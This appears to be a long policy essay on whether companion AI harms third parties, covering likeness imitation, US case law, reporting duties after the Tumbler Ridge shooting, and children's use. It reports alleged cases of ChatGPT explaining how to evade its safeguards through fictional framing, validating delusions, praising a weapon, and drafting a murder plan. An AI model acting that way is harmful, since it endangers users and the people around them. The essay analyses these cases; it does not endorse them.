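Adding up small losses to third parties seems a reasonable way to decide whether to fund research or publish sycophancy ratings. It is a less reasonable basis for letting an official decide how sternly a chatbot should speak to adults about their families. Users also lose something if a companion tries so hard to be fair to absent people that it can't offer comfort. Advice that helps bring about violence is a separate matter, because the harm is no longer trivial.

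### Imitating a real person

Even someone who agrees to be imitated by an AI may not agree to everything the imitation does. In 2023 the American influencer Caryn Marjorie licensed CarynAI, an AI version of herself that talked to fans for a dollar a minute. It soon began having sexually explicit conversations, which she said she had not intended.

Some chatbots imitate real people who never agreed to it. Reuters reported in August 2025 that Meta's platforms hosted dozens of flirtatious chatbots that used the names and likenesses of celebrities, including Taylor Swift and Scarlett Johansson, without their permission. Private individuals are easier targets in one respect, because a former boyfriend may have years of a woman's messages, photographs and voice notes to upload.

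If she finds out, she has a complaint under all three tests. She has suffered distress and perhaps fear, and unlike the neighbour who dislikes what others do, she is the person the conduct is about. If nuisance did not require an interest in land, her case would look stronger than that of the flat owners in *Fearn*, because she can't shield herself as they could by lowering their blinds.

The tests give different answers if the woman being imitated never finds out. Ripstein would treat the imitation like the undetected nap, as a wrong even if it does no harm, while Feinberg could object only if it sets back an interest in controlling her sexual likeness. An economist who measured her loss by its effect on her life would find no loss. It is better to ask what she would have charged for permission, and many people would refuse at any price.

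Chatbots that imitate dead people raise a similar problem. In 2024 Drew Crecente discovered a chatbot on Character.AI that used the name and photograph of his daughter Jennifer, whom a former boyfriend had murdered in 2006. The company removed it. If people's interests can outlive them, as Feinberg argued, we can say that the chatbot harmed Jennifer, but her father's distress is reason enough to take it down.

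Lawmakers have started to prohibit sexual imitations made for private use, but the bans mostly cover only pictures. In England and Wales, it has been an offence since February 2026 to create, or ask someone to create, a fake intimate image of an adult without consent, even if nobody else ever sees it. The image must look like a photograph or film, so the offence doesn't cover a companion that imitates a woman only by text or voice. South Korea went further in 2024 and made it a crime to possess or watch sexual deepfakes. The US federal Take It Down Act of 2025 is narrower. It punishes people who publish such images or threaten to, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request, but it doesn't cover an adult who makes a sexual image of another adult and keeps it private.

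Extending the English offence to text could make it too broad. People have always had fantasies about others who would not approve, and some have written them down. Punishing a man for a story about his ex in his diary would go too far, and typing the same story into a chatbot isn't obviously worse. But the chatbot's provider stores the story, could leak it, and charges him to have the chatbot play her.

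That suggests providers should have a duty not to build a sexual companion from a real person's photographs, recordings or messages without her permission. Providers could enforce this when someone uploads the material or names a celebrity. They would miss a user who asks an invented companion to act like "Anna", but they probably shouldn't try to catch him, because they would have to find out who Anna is.

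### Private material in American courts

American courts have considered several times whether what people watch in private harms others enough to justify a ban. In Stanley v Georgia (1969), the Supreme Court overturned a man's conviction for possessing obscene films in his home. Georgia had argued that such films could lead to sexual violence. Justice Thurgood Marshall saw little evidence for this, and compared the law to a ban on chemistry books on the grounds that somebody might use one to distil spirits at home.

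In Osborne v Ohio (1990), the court allowed a ban on the private possession of sexual photographs of children. Making the photographs involves abusing a child, and their continued existence prolongs the injury. The majority accepted that Ohio was trying to destroy the market for such pictures, whereas Georgia had been trying to control what Stanley thought.

In Ashcroft v Free Speech Coalition (2002), the US Supreme Court struck down a ban on sexual images that appeared to show children even if no real child was involved. The government had argued that such images encouraged abusers and helped them to groom children. The court replied that any harm depended on a crime that a viewer might commit later, and it called the causal link "contingent and indirect". The challengers had not contested a separate ban on altering innocent pictures of real children, and the court noted that the altered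 pictures do affect real children's interests.

In Brown v Entertainment Merchants Association (2011), California cited psychological research to defend a law against selling violent video games to minors. The court struck the law down. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote for the majority that the studies mostly showed correlation, and that the effects they found were small and no different from those of cartoons.

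On this reasoning, sexual imitation of a real person is easier to prohibit than flattering advice. The woman's likeness is in the material itself, as with the altered pictures in Ashcroft, so her complaint doesn't depend on what the user does next. But the court has not extended Osborne to adults. Flattering advice harms other people only through the user's later conduct. The randomised experiments on sycophancy are better evidence than California had, but they didn't measure how participants later treated other people.

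How these precedents apply to AI is unsettled. In 2025 a federal judge in Wisconsin held that Stanley protected a man's private possession of obscene AI-generated images of children who do not exist, but not his making or sending them. Prosecutors appealed. The same year, a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage of a case against Character.AI, to hold that a chatbot's replies are speech. If they aren't, providers can't rely on Ashcroft or Brown as film and game companies can. The decisions also concern speech more than harm. Someone who thinks constitutional law protects speech too strongly can accept the evidence in Brown and still support the law that the Court struck down.

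### Fewer partners and fewer births

People who give up dating for a companion AI take nothing that belonged to anyone else. They are like a neighbour who spoils a view, which, according to Aldred's Case, is not grounds for a lawsuit. The only objection might be economic, if their leaving makes everyone else's search for a partner longer.

Companion AI could also leave strangers worse off if it leads people to have fewer children. A child may grow up to pay taxes and support other people's pensions, and the parents don't receive most of that benefit. But children also use schools and hospitals, so whether there is a net loss, and how large it is, depends on the country.

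There is little evidence for such an effect. The American birth rate fell from about 2.1 children per woman in 2007 to about 1.6 in 2023, and ChatGPT appeared only at the end of 2022. Companion AI can't have caused most of that fall, though it could still contribute to a later one.

Even if companion AI were proven to lower birth rates, that would not show that it harms anyone in the sense the harm principle requires. A child who is never conceived can't be harmed, and pensioners have no right to demand that strangers have children. The Soviet Union took the opposite view and, from 1941, taxed childless men and childless married women. A tax on companion AI would seem less crude but would be more poorly targeted, since it would also fall on widowers, parents and people who never wanted children. Governments that want more births can pay for childcare or housing, which helps people who want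 a family without restricting anyone else.

### Distress, and wrongs without victims

In 1998 police in Houston entered John Lawrence's apartment after a false report about a man with a gun, and arrested him and another man for having sex. Texas could not point to anyone the men had harmed, and relied on the majority's moral disapproval. In Lawrence v Texas (2003) the Supreme Court held that this disapproval could not justify making the men criminals. Justice Anthony Kennedy noted that the case did not involve minors, coercion, public conduct or prostitution.

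The decision protects intimacy between two adults, and a court could refuse to extend it to a person and a commercial product. But its reasoning about disapproval applies to anyone who objects to AI romance simply because it exists. A judge in a nuisance case would ask what the objector could see or hear. Only an economist who counted every preference would give the objection weight, and the example of Prude and Lewd shows why a liberal economist would not.

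Some critics think that certain acts with machines are wrong even if they distress nobody. The legal scholar John Danaher gives the most careful version of this argument in *Robotic Rape and Robotic Child Sexual Abuse*, which discusses sex robots that refuse consent or look like children. He considers "purely robotic" acts, which by definition make the user neither more nor less likely to hurt a person, and assumes that the robot can't suffer.

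Danaher's argument has two premises:

- The criminal law may properly deal with some wrongful conduct even if it harms nobody else.
- Purely robotic acts of rape and child abuse are wrong in the relevant way.

He supports the second premise with work by the philosopher Stephanie Patridge on video games. He argues that someone who enjoys such an act in simulation either wants the real thing or is insensitive to what the act means in a society where sexual violence is common. He also cites an experiment in which people found it very hard to smash a fake baby's head on a table, though they knew it was fake. In his view, a person who enjoys simulated abuse must either lack that reluctance or have suppressed it.

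The obvious objection is that this is legal moralism, and Danaher agrees that it is. He says that leading liberal theories would not allow the ban, admits he has a lot of sympathy for them, and defends his first premise only by showing that it follows from the theories of two other philosophers. Steven Wall thinks the law may protect people's moral character because a good life depends on it. Antony Duff thinks the law may condemn wrongs that are properly the public's concern. A reader who rejects both theories has no reason to accept the conclusion. If Danaher is right about the liberal theories, anyone who wants to ban these robots without evidence of harm to people has to accept some form of moralism.

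Danaher's inference about character is also questionable, at least for robots that resemble adults. He cites a study of 92 men in which more than 40% reported rape fantasies. If such fantasies are that common, acting one out with a machine may reveal little about how somebody regards real people. Danaher's own reasoning makes the inference even weaker for chatbots. He thinks robots reveal more than games because the user acts with his own body on a physical object, which a person typing a story with a companion AI doesn't do.

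Danaher says that liberals could also support a ban if the robots led to more abuse, but that he would drop the case for one if they reduced it, because real victims matter far more. He expects the evidence to be ambiguous, as it is for pornography, and thinks this slightly favours a ban on rape robots, since the law should not risk worsening attitudes to consent. The Stanley court drew the opposite conclusion from weak evidence. Who should bear the burden of proof depends on how much one values the freedom at stake, so ambiguous evidence can't settle the matter for someone who doesn't already share Danaher's view.

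Legislators usually prefer to argue from harm. In 2018 the US House of Representatives passed a bill against child sex dolls and robots that included the claim that they lead to rape (Danaher 2019, *Regulating Child Sex Robots*). This is the pattern Harcourt described. Chatterjee, another legal scholar, thinks it difficult to justify the same range of restrictions for dolls and robots that are fantasy creations. She proposes separate offences for them, with an exception for objects that people make themselves solely for private use. The exception takes account of the maker's privacy, while the offences still apply to commercial suppliers.

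### Rules for providers

Danaher points out that enforcing a ban on users would require surveillance of their homes, while a ban on manufacturers would intrude much less. The same is true of companion AI, and a company's interest in profit deserves less weight than a person's interest in their intimate life. Huntington writes in *AI Companions and Family Law* that the law has never treated close relationships as purely private. Family law already intervenes where an imbalance of power makes a relationship harmful, and she finds such an imbalance between users and technology companies.

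Users can reply that a rule for the provider restricts them too, as Mill argued about the Maine Law's ban on selling alcohol. In 2023 Replika abruptly removed erotic role-play, and the outcry eventually forced the company to restore it, as Zhang and Xie (2026) report in *The fragility of AI companionship*. When another companion service, Soulmate, shut down, some users felt grief comparable to losing a loved one. Both changes affected users without penalising anyone for using a chatbot.

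American courts have both accepted and rejected this reply. In United States v Reidel (1971), the Supreme Court allowed the government to punish a man for mailing obscene books to willing adults, although Stanley had protected their right to read them at home. In 2007 a federal appeals court upheld Alabama's ban on selling sex toys. But in 2008 another appeals court struck down a similar ban in Texas, reasoning that people who can't buy a device can't use it in private.

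The Texas decision is more convincing as a matter of principle. A right to use something that no one may supply is worth little, and few people can build their own companion AI. A rule for providers is easier to justify than a ban on use, but users' losses still count in full. In the worked example of the couple, the user would lose the same $20 from a ban whether the law applied to him or to the company.

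Requiring consent before an AI sexually imitates a real person restricts users little, since they can still have an invented companion, and it protects someone with a strong complaint. Banning messages that make people feel guilty for logging off also restricts users little, since few would ask for them. Both rules look justified, though the case for the second depends partly on the user's own interests as well as harm to third parties.

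A law against selling any romantic AI companion to adults would end the whole relationship, even for people who live alone and have no family to neglect. Its supporters would need to show serious harm to others that narrower rules could not prevent, and nobody has yet measured such harm. Even when a change to an existing companion is justified, providers should give users notice and time to adjust, because a sudden change can hurt them in a way that a change to an ordinary product can't.

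## May private conversations with AI be monitored to protect other people?

A provider can stop its companion chatbots from sending guilt-inducing messages without reading anyone's chats. Preventing a shooting may require reading them, because the only warning may be in the attacker's conversations with a chatbot, and the provider would have to search everyone else's conversations too to find it.

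### What OpenAI knew before the Tumbler Ridge shooting

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated systems flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, who had described scenarios involving gun violence. Van Dort writes in *Closing the Reporting Gap* that about a dozen employees reviewed the posts. Some wanted to tell the police, but the company only banned the account. Van Rootselaar opened a second account, which OpenAI says it discovered after the shooting.

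On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar, by then 18, killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then went to the local secondary school, where she killed five students and an educational assistant and injured about two dozen other people before killing herself.

Two weeks later O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained the company's decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister. She wrote that in June 2025 OpenAI had not found the "credible and imminent planning" that its rules then required before it reported an account to the police. The company had since made the rules more flexible, because a user may be dangerous without mentioning a target, a method or a date. Under the new rules, it would have reported the account. O'Leary also promised a direct contact for the Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return.

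OpenAI had begun revising its rules several months before this letter, so the changes were not purely a response to the shooting. But it apparently did not agree to apply the new rules to older cases until March 2026, after the minister asked Sam Altman to do so, according to Tumbler RidgeLines' *OpenAI makes changes to safeguard Canadians, says Solomon*. Altman later apologised to the town for not alerting the police.

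Seven families sued OpenAI in April, according to NPR's *Families sue OpenAI over Canadian mass shooter's use of ChatGPT* (2026). They accuse the company of negligence for not telling the police, and of supplying a defective product that reinforced violent thoughts instead of challenging them. Thirty more people who were at the school sued in September. They allege that OpenAI's safety team found a credible threat to real people and advised calling the police, but that the department responsible for public relations overruled the team. OpenAI denies this, according to Bond's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026). British Columbia's government sued in October.

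OpenAI first argued that the cases belong in British Columbia's courts, where the witnesses and records are (motions quoted in Weichel, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*, 2026). It has also asked the court to dismiss the suits, arguing that it does not have a psychotherapist's "special duty to warn" (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits*, 2026). A less redacted version of that motion became public on 7 December 2026, weeks after OpenAI filed it (IT之家, *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警*, 2026).

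In the motion, OpenAI says that ChatGPT refused Van Rootselaar's requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. The magazine Mother Jones has reported that ChatGPT also told her how to get around its safeguards by presenting mass shootings as fiction. Both accounts could be true, since ChatGPT could have refused some requests and granted others. The refusals may also count against OpenAI, because they suggest that its software kept detecting a problem, although that doesn't mean an employee knew about it.

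Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley's ruling of 3 December was about whether the chats should stay secret. She had not ruled on the duty to warn when the motion became public. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that she refused to seal all the chats and allowed only narrow redactions, such as removing advice on making weapons. She also found that OpenAI had not shown that the Stored Communications Act, a US law restricting disclosure of electronic messages, applies to ChatGPT. If it doesn't, chats may have less legal protection than emails, and the Act would not stop a provider from passing them to the police.

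### Other lawsuits over violence

A woman suing over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. OpenAI replied that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Her suit is separate from Florida's public-nuisance claim against the company.

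In Connecticut, the estate of a woman whose son allegedly killed her and then himself is suing OpenAI. The suit alleges that ChatGPT validated his paranoid delusions for months, according to *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice* by Edelson PC, the law firm that brought the case and also represents Tumbler Ridge families. A suit filed in November 2026 alleges that ChatGPT fed a North Carolina woman's delusions that her husband was abusive, then wrote a "personalized plan" to help her murder him (Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot*).

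If the allegations in Connecticut and North Carolina are true, ChatGPT helped create the danger. A duty to report users to the police would address only part of the problem, because better replies might have prevented the danger.

### When a therapist must protect a stranger

In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at the University of California, Berkeley, told a psychologist at the university's hospital that he was going to kill a young woman. He didn't name her, but the psychologist could easily have worked out that she was Tatiana Tarasoff. At the psychologist's request, the campus police detained Poddar, but they found him rational and let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff, who was abroad for the summer, or her parents. Poddar killed her after she came home.

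American law does not usually require people to control someone else's conduct or to warn the people he threatens, but it makes an exception for those who have a special relationship with the dangerous person or the victim. In Tarasoff v Regents of the University of California (1976), California's Supreme Court held that a therapist has such a relationship with a patient. A therapist who concludes, or by professional standards should have concluded, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to someone must take reasonable care to protect that person. Depending on the case, this could mean warning the victim or calling the police.

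The campus police also knew about the threat, but the court held that they had no duty to warn Tarasoff because they had no special relationship with her or with Poddar. Knowledge of a danger was therefore not enough to create that duty.

California later limited the duty. In Thompson v County of Alameda (1980), the county had released a young offender who had said he would kill a child in his neighbourhood. He did so within a day. The court held that the county had no duty to warn, because he had not threatened any particular child. Since 1985, a therapist in California has been liable only if the patient communicated a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim.

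AI providers resemble therapists in some ways. Many users confide in chatbots, and according to O'Leary's letter, mental-health experts help OpenAI assess difficult cases. But a therapist accepts a particular patient, usually knows who he is and can ask what he meant. A provider may have only an email address and a few pages of text that could be a threat, fiction or a joke. If merely using a chatbot created a special relationship, OpenAI would have one with every ChatGPT user, including people who only ask for recipes.

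The comparison is closer once trained staff have read a particular user's chats and judged how dangerous the user is. Even then, the Tumbler Ridge families may struggle to show there was an identifiable victim, because public accounts of the flagged chats mention gun violence but no named target. Requiring an identifiable victim makes more sense for a duty to warn victims than for a duty to tell the police, who can visit someone without knowing whom he might attack. *Tarasoff* will bind Corley only if California law governs the dispute.

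A dissenting judge in *Tarasoff* feared that the duty would make patients less willing to confide in therapists, leaving more dangerous people untreated. The economist Griffin Edwards tested this in 2014 by comparing states that adopted such duties at different times, and estimated that mandatory duties raised homicides by about 5%. Other differences between the states could explain the result, but his estimate is a reason not to assume that more warnings mean fewer deaths.

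Chatbot users can leave more easily than patients can. OpenAI says that after several cautious replies, Van Rootselaar complained about the new version of ChatGPT and wrote that she would switch to another AI. Her use of ChatGPT then fell by more than 90%.

### Fewer than one correct flag in a hundred

OpenAI already searches chats for signs of violence. According to its *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), automated systems flag conversations, trained staff review them in context, and the company notifies the police if it finds an imminent and credible risk to others. As with the test for violent drinkers, how well such a system works depends on how rare dangerous people are.

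Suppose that 500 of a service's 500 million users are planning violence, and that a detector catches 90% of them and wrongly flags only 0.01% of everyone else. It would correctly flag 450 people, but it would also flag about 50,000 who are not planning violence, so fewer than 1% of its flags would be correct.

The table compares this detector with two alternatives. The more sensitive detector catches 99% of planners but wrongly flags 0.1% of other users. In the last row, human reviewers check the first detector's flags, keeping 90% of the correct ones and 1% of the mistakes.

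| System | Planners found | Other people flagged | Correct flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| First detector | 450 | 50,000 | 0.9% |
| More sensitive detector | 495 | 500,000 | 0.1% |
| First detector with human review | 405 | 500 | 45% |

The more sensitive detector finds 45 more planners but flags 450,000 more innocent people, or 10,000 for each extra planner. Human review greatly improves the odds that a flagged person is a planner, but it requires strangers to read the chats of 50,000 innocent people and still misses 95 planners. Real reviewers might do worse, since OpenAI's staff disagreed about Van Rootselaar.

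The harm from a false flag depends on what happens next. An innocent user loses little if the chatbot merely replies more cautiously, but a police visit is far more serious. OpenAI has said that an unannounced visit could distress a young person, and Van Dort adds that the arrival of police can escalate a situation. Sending officers to all 50,450 people would be indefensible, but police could reasonably look into the 905 who remain after review.

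### Mandatory reporting or transparency

According to Van Dort, no Canadian or American law would have required OpenAI to report Van Rootselaar. The Stored Communications Act, where it applies, allows but doesn't require a provider to disclose messages in an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury.

Van Dort proposes a reporting duty modelled on American rules about child sexual abuse material. Those rules require providers to report such material to a national tipline once they know about it, but not to search for it. The largest providers face fines of up to $850,000 for failing to report. Van Dort would create a similar tipline for serious and imminent threats, and independent experts would decide which reports to pass to the police. The European Union's Digital Services Act already requires large platforms to report suspected threats to life.

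Giansante, in *The Tumbler Ridge Shooting and Canada’s AI Accountability Gap*, compares AI companies to banks, which must report suspected money laundering. She argues that companies will tend to do nothing if they set their own thresholds and face no penalty for getting them wrong. Tim Marple, who used to work on OpenAI's investigations team, also supports mandatory reporting. He told Bond that the only people examining AI companies' safety systems are those who profit from them.

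These arguments are persuasive when employees have read a threat and believe it. But Van Dort wants providers to report what their algorithms flag as serious, which in the example would send 50,000 innocent people's chats to an outside body. Abuse images are also easier to report accurately than threats, because the image itself is illegal and software can match it to known copies. Whether a sentence is a threat depends on what the writer meant.

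A reporting duty can produce many reports even if it doesn't require searching. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to the child-protection tipline in the first half of 2026, or about 700 a day. Van Dort also accepts that a reporting law might not resolve a case like Tumbler Ridge, where it was unclear whether the threat was imminent.

In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, says he thinks reporting more chatbot users to the police would be a mistake. He distinguishes rules about what a chatbot may say from rules that make companies monitor what users say. He worries that a low threshold for reporting would send police to innocent people's homes, and that the same duty would presumably extend to emails, text messages and documents stored online. He would require companies to publish their standards for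 reporting users and how many reports they make each year.

Geist would have the government develop uniform reporting thresholds if the companies' own turn out to be too strict. Publishing a threshold would not by itself have protected anyone in Tumbler Ridge, but legislators can't sensibly change it without knowing how many users each company reports and how often those reports are right. The police would have to provide the second figure.

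In June, Canada's government introduced *Bill C-34* (House of Commons of Canada, 2026), which includes part of this approach. The bill covers chatbots that can simulate a lasting human-like relationship, even if they were sold for another purpose. According to the law firm McCarthy Tétrault, companies would have to describe how they refer serious risks to the police and disclose how often they do so.

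One section of Bill C-34 is headed "Proactive search of content not required", but another would require chatbots to interrupt a conversation immediately if the user expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure someone. An Epoch Times opinion article, *Bill C-34’s AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk*, objects that companies would have to monitor every chat to comply.

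The objection is right that software would have to check every message. But a chatbot already processes every message to answer it, and it could end a conversation without alerting an employee or keeping a record. The threat to privacy is much greater if the result of the check is shared or stored outside the conversation.

### Scanning everyone or acting on what is known

In *On Liberty*, Mill says that if someone is "evidently preparing to commit a crime", the authorities or a private person may step in before it happens. He also warns that governments can abuse the power to prevent crime far more easily than the power to punish it.

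A provider whose employees have read a credible plan to harm someone may therefore call the police. Whether the state may compel it to do so depends on how one reads Mill's principle. If the provider merely knows about the plan, like the landlord who overheard his lodger, only the widest reading clearly allows compulsion. If its chatbot encouraged the plan, the provider is part of the chain of events, and the middle reading allows compulsion too. Feinberg would justify compulsion more directly, because he supports a duty to carry out easy rescues, and a phone call is a very easy one.

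A law requiring providers to scan every chat is harder to defend. Nearly all the people it would affect are harmless, and only the widest reading of Mill would let the state burden them to catch someone else. The register of poison sales he endorsed is the best precedent, but it covered only purchases of something dangerous, while scanning would also cover conversations about grief, fantasies and marital problems. Extra checks on requests for help with weapons would be closer to what Mill accepted.

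Nuisance law supports a similar distinction, if we again ignore its land requirement. A general fear that some chatbot users are violent is as speculative as the neighbours' fears about the parolees' home in Connecticut, while a specific and credible threat is much stronger evidence. Under *Fearn*, constant observation is also an injury in itself. Users arguably accept OpenAI's monitoring when they choose ChatGPT, but that choice would mean little if the law required every provider to monitor its users.

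Economists could support general scanning more readily. If reviewing each of the 50,450 flags cost $20, the total would be about $1 million, which would be cheap if it prevented even one murder. But if being watched made the service worth 10 cents less to each of 500 million users, that would add $50 million to the cost. The benefit depends on how many attacks the police would prevent, which nobody knows. For example, the police questioned Poddar, but he still killed Tarasoff. People planning violence can also run a model on their own computer or switch to a provider that doesn't scan, while everyone else would still be watched.

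Strangers benefit when a provider reports a real threat, but the provider bears the cost, so it may report too few. This externality is a good reason for a legal duty to report. A duty that covers only known threats is cheaper than general scanning, but a provider could avoid it by not looking for threats. If providers are fined for missed reports but face no consequences for false ones, their safest choice is to report almost everyone. Requiring human review before each report would limit overreporting, and published reporting figures would help expose a provider that had stopped looking.

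Changing a chatbot's design doesn't require anyone to read users' chats. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, a Canadian research centre, argues that mandatory reporting is a last resort that works only once harm is imminent, and that rules should address design decisions earlier. For example, providers could train chatbots not to praise users' weapons or teach users how to evade the chatbots' safeguards. According to The Canadian Press' summary of the Mother Jones reports, ChatGPT called an ammunition device that Van Rootselaar had made "super cute".

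Such changes are preferable to general scanning under all three frameworks, because they can protect strangers while placing little burden on most users. However, a cautious chatbot may refuse to help a crime novelist. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, told NPR that overly strict regulation could make chatbots less useful to people who need them, and that the causes of an atrocity are often unclear. Nobody has measured how much violence a less agreeable chatbot would prevent, since the experiments on sycophancy dealt only with ordinary quarrels.

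OpenAI also announced in April 2026 that adult users would soon be able to choose someone for the company to notify when they may need support. This respects privacy because the user agrees in advance, but someone planning a murder is unlikely to sign up. Better replies from the AI can't warn a victim either. A narrow duty to tell the police is therefore still justified when a provider's employees have read a threat and believe it.

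## Does a child's use of an AI assistant fall outside the limits set for adults?

Mill's harm principle covers only adults. He writes that people who still need others to look after them "must be protected against their own actions as well as against external injury". On this view, if an AI teddy bear makes a seven-year-old miserable, the state can act without showing that anyone else was harmed.

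Mill lets the law set the age at which this protection ends. California and New York passed chatbot laws in 2026 that protect everyone under 18. CCIA (2026), a trade group for technology companies, urged New York to end the protection at 13 so that teenagers would keep their access to information. Any single cutoff is crude, because a 17-year-old needs much less looking after than a seven-year-old and will soon have an adult's freedom. As children get older, rules made for their own good come to resemble the paternalism that Mill rejects for adults.

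Excluding children from the principle also doesn't settle whether parents or the state should protect them, or how much a rule for children may burden everyone else.

### Is the child an outsider to the parent's bargain?

Suppose a mother buys her son a talking bear. The boy is a party to his conversations with the bear, but he is a third party to the sale, which is between his mother and the toy company. Economists would expect her to take his interests into account because she loves him. But she can do this only for effects she knows about, and she may not be in the room when the bear asks him not to go to sleep yet.

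Mill complains that people talk as if a man's children were literally part of him. He counts a father's treatment of his son as conduct towards someone else. He wants the state to insist that every child gets an education, to test children from an early age, and to fine a father if his child can't read, unless the father has a good excuse.

Some rules that protect children aren't paternalistic. Making a seven-year-old put his AI teddy bear away at eight o'clock for his own good is paternalism, but forbidding the company to build a bear that pleads with him restricts the company to protect another person, which the harm principle allows. An adult's consent would usually remove the wrong, but a seven-year-old can't give valid consent, and it is unclear how far his mother can consent for him.

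Feinberg argued in a 1980 essay, *The Child's Right to an Open Future*, that adults hold some rights in trust for the person a child will become. A mother who lets a company keep everything her son tells an AI toy bear gives away privacy he may want when he is 30. On Feinberg's view, she can violate his right to that privacy years before he is able to exercise it.

If every effect on a child counted as a reason for the state to step in, officials could review bedtimes and meals. Mill's second test, whether interfering does more good than harm, has to rule out most such interference. Parents usually know their children better than officials do. Mill also distrusted the state as a teacher, and called a general state education "a mere contrivance for moulding people to be exactly like one another". He wanted the state to require education but let parents choose it.

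### When may the state overrule parents?

American courts also start by trusting parents. In 1922 Oregon's voters approved a law requiring most children aged eight to 16 to attend public schools. The Supreme Court struck it down in Pierce v Society of Sisters (1925), holding that it unreasonably interfered with parents' freedom to direct their children's upbringing. Private schools sued because they stood to lose their pupils, and the Court let them rely on the parents' liberty.

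Prince v Massachusetts (1944) shows the limit of that liberty. Sarah Prince, a Jehovah's Witness and her nine-year-old niece's guardian, took the girl out one evening to offer religious magazines on the street. The Court upheld Prince's conviction under child-labour law without requiring proof that the girl had come to any harm that evening. The majority reasoned that parents' freedom to make martyrs of themselves does not allow them to make martyrs of children who are too young to choose for themselves.

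A ban on AI tutors at home would resemble Oregon's law, because it would replace the parents' choice of education with the state's. A ban on chatbots that express romantic interest in a ten-year-old is much closer to Prince. Some rules don't overrule parents. In Ginsberg v New York (1968), the Court let the state ban the sale of sexual magazines to under-17s, and noted that parents could still buy them for their children.

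A child may also disagree with the parents. In Wisconsin v Yoder (1972), the Court let Amish parents take their children out of school after eighth grade, and Justice William Douglas objected that the judges should have asked the children what they wanted. With chatbots, parents and children are likely to disagree about what the child can keep secret. A gay teenager may tell a chatbot what he can't tell his father, and a rule giving parents every transcript could put him in danger. An abused child has even more reason to want privacy.

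### Siblings, classmates, teachers and visitors

A girl whose brother now plays only with his talking toy dinosaur has lost a playmate. Feinberg would say that her brother hasn't wronged her, and a judge in a nuisance case would call the toy an ordinary use of the home. Economists would count her loss, but there is little the state could usefully add, because her parents can weigh that loss against her brother's fun and put the toy away for the afternoon.

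Classmates are more exposed, because their protection depends on other children's parents. If a boy uses a chatbot to make a sexual image of a girl in his class, she has a strong complaint under all three tests, and she still has to share a classroom with him. The case against the provider is also stronger than if the user were an adult, because a 12-year-old's choice is less free and less informed, and so excuses the company less.

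A teacher who spends her Sunday working out which essays a chatbot wrote loses time, and the price of a chatbot subscription doesn't reflect that loss. If the school ranks its pupils, those who cheat also wrong the honest ones. But schools can set their own rules and hold exams in a classroom without computers, which illustrates Coase's point that the victim may have the cheapest remedy. Small schools may find that remedy expensive, and teachers will still have some extra work.

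The visiting cousin whose voice a toy records has no nuisance claim, but Ripstein's principle would support her because the company takes something of hers without permission. A button that the child must hold down to talk, or software that deletes each recording after the toy replies, could also prevent most of the harm cheaply. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American rules on children's data, has acted on this sort of harm. In 2023, for example, Amazon agreed to pay $25 million to settle charges that included keeping children's Alexa voice recordings for too long.

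Talking toys can also expose information about people who never speak to them. In January 2026 Wired reported that the maker of a talking toy called Bondu had left about 50,000 chat logs open to anyone with a Google account. Some of the records named the children's relatives.

### Do children treat people as they treat machines?

Parents sometimes worry that a child who barks orders at a smart speaker will do the same to people. Alexis Hiniker and colleagues tested a harmless version of this in *Can Conversational Agents Change the Way Children Talk to People?* (2021). An animated character on a tablet taught 22 children aged five to ten to say "bungo" whenever it began to speak slowly, which made it speed up again. When a second character slowed down without reminding them of the word, 77% of the children used it.

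The adults then spoke slowly. In the laboratory, 68% of the 19 children whose parents did this said "bungo" to them, often as a joke about the parent acting like a robot. When a researcher spoke slowly, only 18% of the 22 children said it, and most waited politely. At home over the next day, 11 of the 20 parents who tried again heard the word.

The children therefore did carry the habit over to people, but mainly to people they could tease. This is mildly reassuring about how children would treat someone they wouldn't tease, such as a grandmother, but not about how they would treat a younger brother. The habit was also new, silly and only a few minutes old, so the experiment can't show what years of giving orders to an agreeable machine would do. The cartoon characters used in 2021 were easy to tell apart from people, and a child may find this harder with a chatbot that remembers her birthday.

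Other research suggests that children are easier for machines to influence than adults are. In a 2018 experiment by Anna-Lisa Vollmer and colleagues, three small robots gave wrong answers to an easy visual test. Adults ignored the robots, but children aged seven to nine did worse than when they answered alone, and 74% of their wrong answers matched the robots'. The result supports Mill's separate treatment of children more than it supports any claim about harm to other people, because influence can be good or bad.

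For *AI in the Early Years* (2026), a University of Cambridge team watched 14 young children play with Gabbo, a talking toy made by Curio. The toy responded poorly to pretend play and to play involving more than one person. If that is typical, a sibling or parent may find it hard to join in. The study was too small to show how often this happens, and it didn't follow the children to see whether they later played less with others.

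The evidence on teenagers comes mostly from surveys. California's legislators cited a 2025 Common Sense Media survey in which 72% of teenagers said they had used an AI companion, according to CC Pulse's *Bay Area Legislators Introduce Bill to Protect Children From AI Companion Chatbots* (2026). The survey did not question the teenagers' friends, but 80% of the users said they spent more time with friends than with AI companions, and 39% said they had used a social skill in real life after practising it on one.

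A 2025 survey by the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American nonprofit, came closer to asking the people affected because it included teachers and parents as well as students. Half the students said that using AI in class made them feel less connected to their teacher. That feeling may not have lasted or changed how they behaved, and using AI in class is different from using an AI companion at home. As with adults, no study shows how much harm children's use of AI does to anyone else.

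### What California and New York have banned

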